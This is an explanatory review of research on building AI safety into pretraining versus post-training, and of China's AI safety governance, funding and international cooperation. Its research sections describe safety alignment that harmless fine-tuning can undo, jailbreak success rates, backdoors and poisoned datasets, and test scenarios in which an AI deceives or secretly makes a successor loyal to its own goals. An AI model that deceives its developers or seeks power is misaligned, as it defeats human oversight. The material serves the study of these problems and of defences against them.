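*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a known link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the model assigns probability *p*, so a token with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit and one with a probability of 0.02 takes about 5.6. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the loss that pretraining minimises, so a model with a lower loss on a dataset also compresses it better. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length.

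Pretraining and safety training then become a single task of compressing several datasets at once into a model of limited size. The model can't capture every pattern, and it saves the most space in total by fitting the largest dataset first. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that invests in its big city before its villages.

To simplify the problem, the team represents all text as zeros and ones arranged in a branching tree. Each path through the tree is a possible response, and each branch has a probability. The model learns the tree down to a certain depth, and larger models learn it to a greater depth. When the team combines datasets, the probability at each branch is an average weighted by their size.

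Ji and colleagues define a model as elastic if, after alignment, a simple procedure can bring it back to within a small fixed distance of its original state using a much smaller dataset than the one used to align it. They call this return "inverse alignment" and measure the distance with compression rates.

Their main theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the much smaller safety set, and D₃ is a still smaller set that someone adds later. Let *k* be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and *l* the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the compression rates for D₁ and D₂, adjusted to make them comparable, then:

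dγ₂/d*l* = Θ(*k* · dγ₁/d*l*)

The symbol Θ means the two sides stay within a constant factor of each other. The added data therefore changes the model's fit to the safety set roughly *k* times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues liken this to pulling on two springs joined end to end. The stiff spring (pretraining) hardly stretches, while the soft one (safety training) stretches a lot.

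### A worked example

Suppose a company pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and then trains it on 100 million tokens of safe answers. A customer fine-tunes the model on one million tokens of gardening advice. Here *k* is 100,000 and *l* is 0.01.

Suppose the constant factor is 1 and training on the gardening advice raises the average loss on pretraining text by one millionth, which nobody would notice. The theorem, as the team interprets it, implies that the average loss per token on the safe answers rises by about 0.1. Over a refusal of 20 tokens, the total loss rises by 2, so the model is only *e*⁻², or about 0.14, times as likely to produce that exact refusal. It may still refuse in different words, but its refusals have become less reliable, even though the customer only wanted better gardening advice.

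The example also shows the theorem's limits. It assumes a model that trains on all three datasets together, so their order makes no difference, whereas real developers train in stages. It also treats the datasets as statistically independent, so the added data is unrelated to safety rather than opposed to it. The proof further assumes that the probabilities in every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues consider this assumption the main weakness of their theory.

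The team also interprets a higher adjusted rate as worse, even though it defines the rate as a constant minus the compression rate, which makes a higher value better. This doesn't affect the ratio between the two changes, but it means the evidence that safety training wears off, rather than just changing more, has to come from experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues first tested whether a model resists alignment. They fine-tuned three base models (Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion), saved each one at three points during fine-tuning, and collected answers from each saved version. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, which continues the alignment, and later versions on earlier versions' answers, which reverses it.

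The team did this with general instructions, questions about common misconceptions, and safety conversations. The training loss was lower going backwards in all 27 comparisons, but the gap varied widely. For Llama 3 on safety conversations, the loss between the first and third versions was 0.2277 going backwards and 0.2709 going forwards. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the losses were nearly equal, at 0.2845 and 0.2883. The two directions also use different answers as their targets, so part of the gap may arise because the earlier answers are easier to predict.

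The second experiment tested for rebound, the tendency of more thoroughly aligned models to revert faster. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe conversations, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models with more positive training started with better scores but lost them more quickly when the negative training began. The decline then slowed, which the team attributes to the models nearing their pretrained state.

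The team compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found stronger rebound in the larger models. Rebound was also stronger after more pretraining, which the team tested on copies of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. The pattern held when the team used direct preference optimisation for the negative training.

The team also reversed the order for film reviews, training on negative examples before positive ones, and again found elasticity. This suggests that models tend to return to whatever they learned in pretraining, good or bad. If so, a model that learned safe behaviour in pretraining should be harder to corrupt. The elasticity experiments did not test this because they never changed the pretraining data.

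These results are difficult to apply to today's leading models. The largest model in the study was Qwen1.5 72B, and the team tested it only on film reviews. The rebound tests on safety conversations used models of up to 7 billion parameters and at most 10,000 safe examples. Developers now use far more data and long runs of reinforcement learning, which could change a model more deeply. Because of the cost, Ji and colleagues did not follow a model through the whole of pretraining and alignment. Their results also concern further training, so they are of little use for judging a closed model that users can question but not retrain.

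### Rewriting harmful text before pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, changed the training data from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers rated the web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher score.

The researchers used a language model to rewrite the milder harmful text (scores 1 to 3) with an explanation of its context and dangers. For example, the model turned a caption for a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens. They turned the worst text (scores 4 and 5) into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics.

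They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages, so the model learned to predict the tag near such text. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

All the models then received ordinary post-training with safety examples. Afterwards they looked equally safe, complying with almost no harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems and tested them again. The table gives the share of harmful requests the models complied with after this harmless training.

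| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals also added | 25.1% |
| With articles on ethics also added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

The elasticity theory would predict a rise like the one from almost zero to 38.8 per cent. The other rows show that pretraining can reduce the problem, but deleting harmful text made it slightly worse. The deletion result agrees with the Harvard experiment on toxic forum posts, in which some exposure made later safety training more effective. It doesn't contradict the case for removing weapons knowledge, which is meant to leave the model unable to answer.

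Without the search procedure, 20.0 per cent of harmful requests still succeeded. This result is more relevant for an open-weight model, because users can leave the procedure out. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning also worked badly, with about 30 per cent of requests succeeding.

The changes had little effect on ability. The average score on nine tests was 42.8 per cent with the original text and 42.9 per cent with all the rewritten material. The evidence on needless refusals is less clear. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in their introduction, but their detailed test on 300 harmless requests showed none.

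Scoring the data adds proportionally less computation when the model being trained is larger. As a rule of thumb, reading a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. One of the team's classifiers was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, so it needed about 14 billion operations to score each token. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters takes less than that, about 10 billion operations per token. For a model with 100 billion parameters, scoring every token would add just over 2 per cent to the computation needed for training. Rewriting would require further computation.

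*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested when to introduce the new material. The researchers trained models on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten text and refusals from the start, after 20 per cent of the training, after 60 per cent, or never. Before adding this material, they used only harmless text. With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the material was added after 20 or 60 per cent, and least safe when it was never added. With the tag-based search, adding it from the start worked best. A developer therefore has to know how people will run the model before choosing a schedule, which is difficult with open weights.

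### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model gets its idea of how an AI assistant behaves from what people write about AI. Much of that writing, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive or seize power. The team, based mainly at Geodesic Research in Cambridge, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens each.

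One version used ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, which flagged 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining data. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and lectures about an AI facing a difficult choice, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one version the AI behaved badly, and in the other it behaved well and the text explained why.

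The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The team wrote synthetic documents only for the questions based on articles, not for those based on textbooks, to see whether the effect would carry over to new situations. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

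| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the good examples had a much larger effect than removing the existing text, and it also helped with the textbook questions. The bad examples made little difference, perhaps because the web already contains plenty of them.

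All four versions then had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the bad action on 9 per cent of the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. The version with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which again resembles the Harvard finding.

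This comparison somewhat disadvantages post-training, because its safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. Post-training on the same subjects as the test might have closed much of the gap. Tice and colleagues also used no reinforcement learning and ran each version only once. They relied on multiple-choice questions, which show what a model selects in a short scenario, not what it would do as an agent with real tools.

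Their method did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Better pretraining therefore does not guarantee that a model will withstand later tampering.

Each full run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 20 hours on a thousand of them. When the researchers added the good examples throughout, average scores on seven ability tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent, and accuracy on easy school science questions fell from 85 to 74 per cent. The team considers these losses minor, but they might matter to a company competing on test scores.

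Adding the documents late took far less compute. The researchers trained a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them synthetic. At the same speed as the full run, that would take under 40 chip-hours, not counting the work of writing the documents. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on the good examples throughout. Average ability fell by 2 percentage points instead of 4.

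The result of adding the documents late doesn't fit well with a simple reading of the elasticity theorem. The model that had the documents throughout training received about eleven times as many synthetic tokens but ended up only slightly better, so timing evidently matters as well as quantity. A Chinese company that builds on someone else's open base model could use the late method without access to the original corpus. It could also use the method to add documents in which assistants defend official political positions, since the technique isn't limited to safety.

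### Endogenous safety and the 45-degree law

Chinese researchers use the term 内生安全, usually translated as endogenous or built-in safety, for safety that is part of a system. The term seems to imply that safety work should start in pretraining. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related term, "endogenous trustworthiness", for safety technology inside the AI system, and contrasts it with exogenous trustworthiness, which comes from external checks and assurance.

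The team, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also proposed the 45-degree law, a guiding principle that AI capability and safety should improve at the same rate, following a diagonal line on a graph of one against the other. The researchers think capability is now far ahead. They mark a "red line" region, where a system could help develop weapons or copy itself without control, and a "yellow line" that should trigger stricter testing before a system reaches that region.

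A 45-degree line is hard to apply literally because capability and safety have no common unit. Changing the scale of either axis changes the slope, so two laboratories could plot the same model on opposite sides of the line. The idea works better as a warning against letting safety research fall behind capability.

Yang and colleagues sort methods for making AI trustworthy into three layers. The first includes unlearning and fine-tuning on good answers, the second human feedback and studying a model's internal workings, and the third a model's ability to reflect on its own decisions. Nearly all of these methods apply to an already pretrained model. They mention pretraining on safety-filtered text, but as something developers of models such as Llama and Qwen already do.

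Shanghai AI Lab's main experiment under the 45-degree law, *SafeWork-R1* (2025), also begins after pretraining. It starts with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a finished Alibaba model that handles text and images. The researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of step-by-step reasoning. They then used three rounds of reinforcement learning to reward safe and accurate answers, discourage needlessly long reasoning and teach the model to check outside sources. Separate models scored its answers on safety, values and knowledge.

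According to Shanghai AI Lab, scores improved by an average of 46.54 per cent on safety tests and 13.45 per cent on seven general tests. The lab says this confirms the 45-degree law. The results are good evidence that post-training can improve safety and general performance together, but the two averages come from different tests and can't establish an angle. The team repeated the method on three other finished models, including one from DeepSeek. It calls the resulting safety "intrinsic", which refers to how the model reasons, not when in training it learned to do so.

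Other recent papers use similar terms in the same way. *R²AI* (2025) builds on the 45-degree law and calls for systems that are safe by construction, but also argues that safety must keep adapting after release, which a fixed corpus can't do. *Safety Instincts* (2025), from a team that includes the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, finds that aligned models give refusals with more confidence than harmful answers, and uses reinforcement learning to reward that confidence. The method requires a model that can already refuse.

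None of these projects compares models with different pretraining data. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* highlights seven technical safety papers by researchers in China and Hong Kong from the first three months of 2025, and none of them tests changes to pretraining either. Their topics include overseeing very capable models, detecting harmful prompts and balancing safety with usefulness in chemistry. This is a small selection from one quarter, so it can't show that nobody in China has run such an experiment, and companies may have done so without publishing.

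### The case for working after pretraining

Even Ji and colleagues at Peking University call cleaning the corpus "not cost-effective", though they consider it an effective way to make a model easier to align. They hope instead for more robust alignment methods. Pretraining can cost far more than post-training. In the Cambridge experiment, the main stage of post-training covered about 4 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the 550 billion in pretraining. A developer who makes a mistake in post-training can try again within days.

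*EGS* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for educational chatbots, argues that retraining large models against each new form of attack is costly and unsustainable. The same argument applies to post-training, and is a reason to use guardrails, which are separate software that checks what goes into and comes out of a model. An operator can update a guardrail without changing the model, which is useful because speed matters even more than cost when threats keep changing.

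*AISA* (2026) aims to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, from signals inside the model as it processes them. The defence is meant to leave the model's weights and the user's prompt unchanged and to add almost no computing time.

Quick updates are particularly valuable in China because the national standard recommends changing keywords weekly. A developer can't pretrain a model again every week, and a corpus contains nothing about scandals that break after it was collected. A company running a public chatbot in China will therefore need controls on the chatbot's answers, at least for political content, whatever it does to its training data.

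The Carnegie Mellon results also partly support this side, because after ordinary safety training, models with and without special pretraining complied with almost no harmful requests. A company that keeps its weights private and controls who can fine-tune them might reasonably conclude that post-training and guardrails are enough for most purposes. However, the tests used standard requests, and a determined attacker would try harder ones.

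The argument is much weaker for developers that publish their weights, because users then control both the guardrails and any further training. Training on good examples at the end of pretraining is a compromise for these companies, since it costs little and they can revise the examples for each new release.

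## Who sets and funds the research, and where Chinese and foreign researchers work together

To test a change to pretraining, researchers must train at least two models from scratch, which few groups can afford without support from a company or government. Funders' priorities therefore affect which questions about training data researchers can answer. In China, standards committees and state-backed testers have the most visible influence on safety work, and they concentrate on finished models and services.

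### Official priorities for 2026

On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced WG9, a working group dedicated to AI safety. Until then a special group on emerging technology had handled the subject alongside others such as quantum computing. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the new group. The vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

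These organisations know the practical problems of cleaning text. CNCERT helped draft the national standard on pretraining data, and Zhou's laboratory built the WanJuan-CC corpus. But the laboratory also develops models, so it has an interest in how strict the group's standards are.

On 4 April TC260 published six priority areas for the year:

- classification and grading of the security of AI applications
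- assessment of how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human interaction
- the safety of AI agents
- guardrails
- "AI data security and personal information protection"

Only the last mentions data, and it could refer to pretraining corpora, leaks of customers' chat records or both. WG9 must also propose a structured system of AI safety standards. That proposal should show whether TC260 intends to add to its existing rules on pretraining data.

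A place on TC260's list leads to a standard rather than a research grant, but it gives the organisations that draft standards a reason to assign staff to the topic. Many Chinese practitioners and policymakers also seem to approach AI governance through data policy, especially the use and security of data. This was the strongest impression that Ran Guo, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), took from the World AI Conference in Shanghai and related events in July 2026.

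CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, influences companies through its tests. In February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which added deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields, and agent safety, all properties of a finished system. The tests from its 2026 programme highlighted in ChinAI cover coding models, smartphones and agents, among others. The one closest to pretraining assesses the trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models, and may cover how developers handle their data.

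In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable". Such a rating does not show whether a weakness came from pretraining or from later training. A company that wants a better rating can therefore choose the cheapest repair, usually more post-training or a guardrail.

CAICT's written advice does cover pretraining. Its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, warns that models absorb bias, private information, false knowledge and backdoors from their training data. It recommends that developers assess each source for legality and safety, clean the data and control how people label it. It also recommends preferring compliant, high-quality text during pretraining to shape a model's understanding of safety. But the three alignment techniques it describes are fine-tuning,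 direct preference optimisation and a form of reinforcement learning, which are all post-training methods.

The report also shows how a research finding can reach policymakers without its qualifications. CAICT writes that 46.6 per cent of the Chinese vocabulary of the GPT series is polluted. In the study by Qingjie Zhang and colleagues, that figure covered only the long Chinese tokens in the vocabulary introduced with GPT-4o. CAICT also presents the team's method as a way to remove violent and discriminatory content, although the team designed it mainly to find spam.

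### Money and computing power

University groups in China rely heavily on competitive grants. The National Natural Science Foundation of China is the main state funder of basic research, and the Ministry of Science and Technology sets national research programmes. A university group's costs vary greatly depending on which stage of training it studies.

The four full training runs in the Cambridge experiment on stories about well-behaved AI would cost about $160,000 at two dollars per chip-hour, excluding salaries and any repeat runs to check whether the results were due to chance. Adding the stories to a finished base model would cost less than $80, so a university group could afford to try dozens of variations.

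Large companies have the chips, but their safety staff may not control them. CAICT found that in big firms, one business department usually handles AI safety and struggles to coordinate the research, computing and legal teams whose help it needs. Such a department would find it hard to persuade the pretraining team to train a second model just to measure the effect of a filter. In October 2026, Concordia AI listed a new safety department at ByteDance among the topics of its newsletter. The new department's effect on pretraining will depend partly on whether it has a say in choosing the data.

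Public commitments give companies some reason to spend money on data safety. In December 2024, 17 companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, and by January 2026 the number had grown to 22. In July 2025, 18 companies published examples of their work on the pledge's six themes, one of which is data security. A company could address that theme by encrypting its training corpus, without removing any harmful documents from it.

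Graylin, who also reported from the Shanghai conference, concluded that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Several people at the conference told him that American chip restrictions make this worse, because laboratories short of computing power have less to spare for testing. This is plausible for pretraining experiments, which need a lot of computing power, but the argument also serves companies that want the same chips to build more capable models. The shortage can't fully explain the low priority given to safety research, since DeepSeek could measure safety on the small models it already trains.

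In September 2024, leading Chinese and Western computer scientists met in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued a statement asking governments to support global funding of safety research. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University.

### How much of the research concerns pretraining

*AI Safety in China: 2024 in Review* (Concordia AI, 2025) found that Chinese institutions published about seven papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. Most of the work concerned alignment and robustness (how well a model keeps its safe behaviour under attack). Studies of models' internal workings made up a small but growing share.

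The number of research groups that focus on the subject also grew, from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December. To qualify, a group needed at least one researcher who had played a leading part in three or more papers. Five company laboratories qualified by December, up from two in May.

Concordia's review has no separate figure for pretraining, but a rough estimate is possible from its numbers. At 18 papers a month, the total for 2024 would be about 216. The three open corpora from that year with published safety filters, WanJuan-CC, ChineseWebText 2.0 and CCI3.0-HQ, would equal about 1.4 per cent of that. Other papers on training data surely appeared, but a 10 per cent share would require more than 20 in total. A few per cent is therefore a reasonable guess for 2024, though it may be too low for later years. For comparison, 17 papers that year, or about 8 per cent, had "agent" in their titles.

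The guess is uncertain partly because of what Concordia AI counts. It says in its 2024 slides that it includes only papers and preprints that have a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and study advanced models, mainly large general models or models for scientific research. A paper about a cleaned corpus could be excluded because it studies data rather than a model. The count also omits unpublished work inside companies.

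None of the seven papers in Concordia's newsletter for early 2025 tested changes to pretraining, but this does little to narrow the range for the share of papers that do. Even if the seven had been a random sample, the true share could still be as high as about 35 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Comparing this with research abroad would require counting foreign papers by the same rules and deciding how to handle joint papers, which would otherwise appear in both totals. The research differs more clearly in type than in quantity. The controlled pretraining experiments on weapons knowledge, planted documents and rewritten harmful text came mainly from Britain and the United States. The Chinese work described in earlier sections is stronger on building and auditing corpora.

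Some Chinese research addresses the same problems after pretraining. Concordia's review lists two position papers on unlearning, other papers that use unlearning against jailbreaks, and two studies on preventing malicious fine-tuning. A later issue of AI Safety in China mentions work on safer protein models. This focus is consistent with the costs described above, since researchers can do such work on an existing open model.

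### A Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

China has connected existing organisations through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Britain and the United States instead set up government institutes to test advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), based on dozens of interviews, describes CnAISDA as a coalition that mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government.

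Its members include Tsinghua University, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The last two built some of the main open corpora, so the association could send people with direct experience of filtering training data to meet foreign counterparts. Tsinghua is central to the association, whose address and telephone number are at the university. Singer and colleagues find the association leaders' claims of government support credible but could not establish its exact relationship with the government.

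In mid-2025 the association showed few signs of testing models itself, whereas the British institute took part in both the weapons-knowledge experiment and the 250-document study. A body that only talks to its counterparts cannot supply the computing power for a joint pretraining experiment. The association's individual members could, since several already test models.

By July 2026 Paul Triolo, who contributed to the same conference report as Graylin, saw these organisations dividing the work, with those in Shanghai building the technical tools for testing advanced models and those in Beijing working out which risks to test for. He also warned that the Shanghai laboratory develops its own models and might also judge its competitors. He found little public evidence that it has the legal power to demand access to other companies' models before release, let alone to their training data.

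### Shared agendas

Chinese and foreign scientists have agreed on several general statements about AI safety. The Singapore Consensus, which Singapore's media and technology regulator published in May 2025, sets out research priorities for making AI trustworthy, reliable and secure. CAICT notes that more than 100 scientists from around the world contributed. The document does not commit any developer to filtering its data.

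The International AI Safety Report has a more formal link to governments. China is one of more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members to the advisory panel for Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition. The report describes curating training data as a way to reduce privacy violations and dangerous knowledge. The panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy, so Chinese participation does not show that Beijing accepts the report's approach to data. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, cited the report in an essay on relations with the United States.

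At the United Nations, governments have mostly discussed access to training data. A resolution that China introduced in July 2024, co-sponsored by the United States and more than 140 other countries, called for multilingual training data to help countries build their AI capacity. More text in neglected languages could also help safety, because a classifier for Arabic or Swahili needs examples in that language, but developers would have more text to screen.

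The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members include Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. According to AI Safety in China, both focus on applications, capacity building and the governance of institutions. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

### Joint papers and borrowed methods

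Zhang's 2025 study of polluted tokens is an example of Chinese and foreign researchers working together on pretraining data. CAICT credits it to a Tsinghua team working with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group. The researchers needed only published vocabularies, so no company had to share its corpus.

Chinese and foreign researchers use each other's data and models more often than they write papers together. For example, the WanJuan-CC team used Google's toxicity data and detector, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers scored harmful text with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They can do this even when their governments are on poor terms because the data and models are open.

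Policy researchers also follow foreign work closely. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the CAICT report cites German research on jailbreaks and Stanford University's annual AI index. The CAICT report's four authors are affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance and two ministries, so foreign findings can reach Chinese officials within months.

Researchers also meet in person. At a conference in Paris in early 2026, Concordia and Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers of the weapons-knowledge experiment, helped organise a workshop on managing the risks of open-weight models. Researchers can learn a filtering method quickly at such a workshop, but a Chinese laboratory would still need the chips to repeat the experiment.

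### Obstacles to closer cooperation

American export controls limit exports of those chips to China. Graylin heard repeatedly that Huawei's processors are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware through partners abroad. Engineers also spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. A foreign university sharing computing power with a Chinese partner would have to consider whether the controls allow it.

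Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials were discussing tighter export controls on advanced models. A broad ban would cut foreign researchers off from the open models they now use to test filtering and unlearning. In an October headline, Concordia wrote that the new rules would not be the end of open weights.

Secrecy about training corpora affects cooperation within China as well as across borders. CAICT observes that companies building on someone else's model can only add guardrails or document libraries to the finished model. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, say China lacks an adequate way to monitor foreign open-source models for backdoors, and propose a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models. Such a centre could test models without access to their corpora, though it might miss some backdoors.

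Researchers in different countries may also disagree about what a filter should remove. Suppose a joint team labels 1,000 web pages. The Chinese and foreign researchers mark the same 40 as pornography, gambling spam or incitement to violence, and the Chinese researchers mark another 25 as harmful to China's national image. A filter that removes all 65 and nothing else has a precision of 100 per cent by the Chinese labels and about 62 per cent by the foreign ones. The team could publish both figures but couldn't agree on a single measure of success.

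Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still described safety mainly as security and control of information. Triolo thinks this is beginning to change and that President Xi's remarks on AI safety at the conference were groundbreaking. Both accounts could be true if new ideas have reached leaders and researchers but have not yet affected the filing process. Graylin expects proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing cyber, biological and chemical knowledge to be more acceptable in China than proposals about losing control of AI. Removing weapons knowledge from training data is a proposal to prevent misuse, and TC260 has already endorsed it in principle.

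Shared definitions would make smaller projects easier. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have produced parallel glossaries of AI terms to try to standardise them. A glossary can keep two teams from unknowingly using "toxic" or "unsafe" to mean different things, though it can't settle whether political content is harmful.

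### Training data and the US–China talks

The Chinese and US governments have not made training data a public part of their talks. Their first official dialogue on AI, in May 2024, led that November to an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) reports that formal discussion of AI risks then stopped, and that the two sides agreed to restart it when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors".

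Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI safety at their September summit in Washington, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

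Some of these topics could lead to discussion of training data. Officials who want to keep dangerous abilities from non-state actors will have to consider open-weight models, and therefore what those models learn in pretraining. The two governments could also use the alert channel to warn each other about a poisoned public dataset, which developers in both countries might have downloaded. That would depend on what they count as a serious incident.

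The US and China already argue about training data as property. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the September summit, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by distilling leading American models, and threatened sanctions. Records of which model wrote each training text would help settle such accusations. But they would also reveal valuable details of how a company trains its models, so developers in either country are unlikely to share them willingly.

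Chinese experts have suggested narrower exchanges. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposes technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a dialogue on terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists content provenance (records of where a text or image came from) among subjects for reciprocal exchange. If AI-generated text carried such records reliably, developers in both countries could more easily find it in a web crawl and decide whether to train on it. Cai adds that China would not accept risk-assessment rules that the United States had defined alone.

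Unofficial meetings may be the easier place to start. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy who took part in several in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, told KPBS that people speak more candidly there because they don't have to reach a public consensus. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credits years of such discussions with making the 2024 nuclear agreement possible. Disputes over chips continued even at the friendly November summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But researchers could compare filters on an open corpus without exchanging chips or company data.
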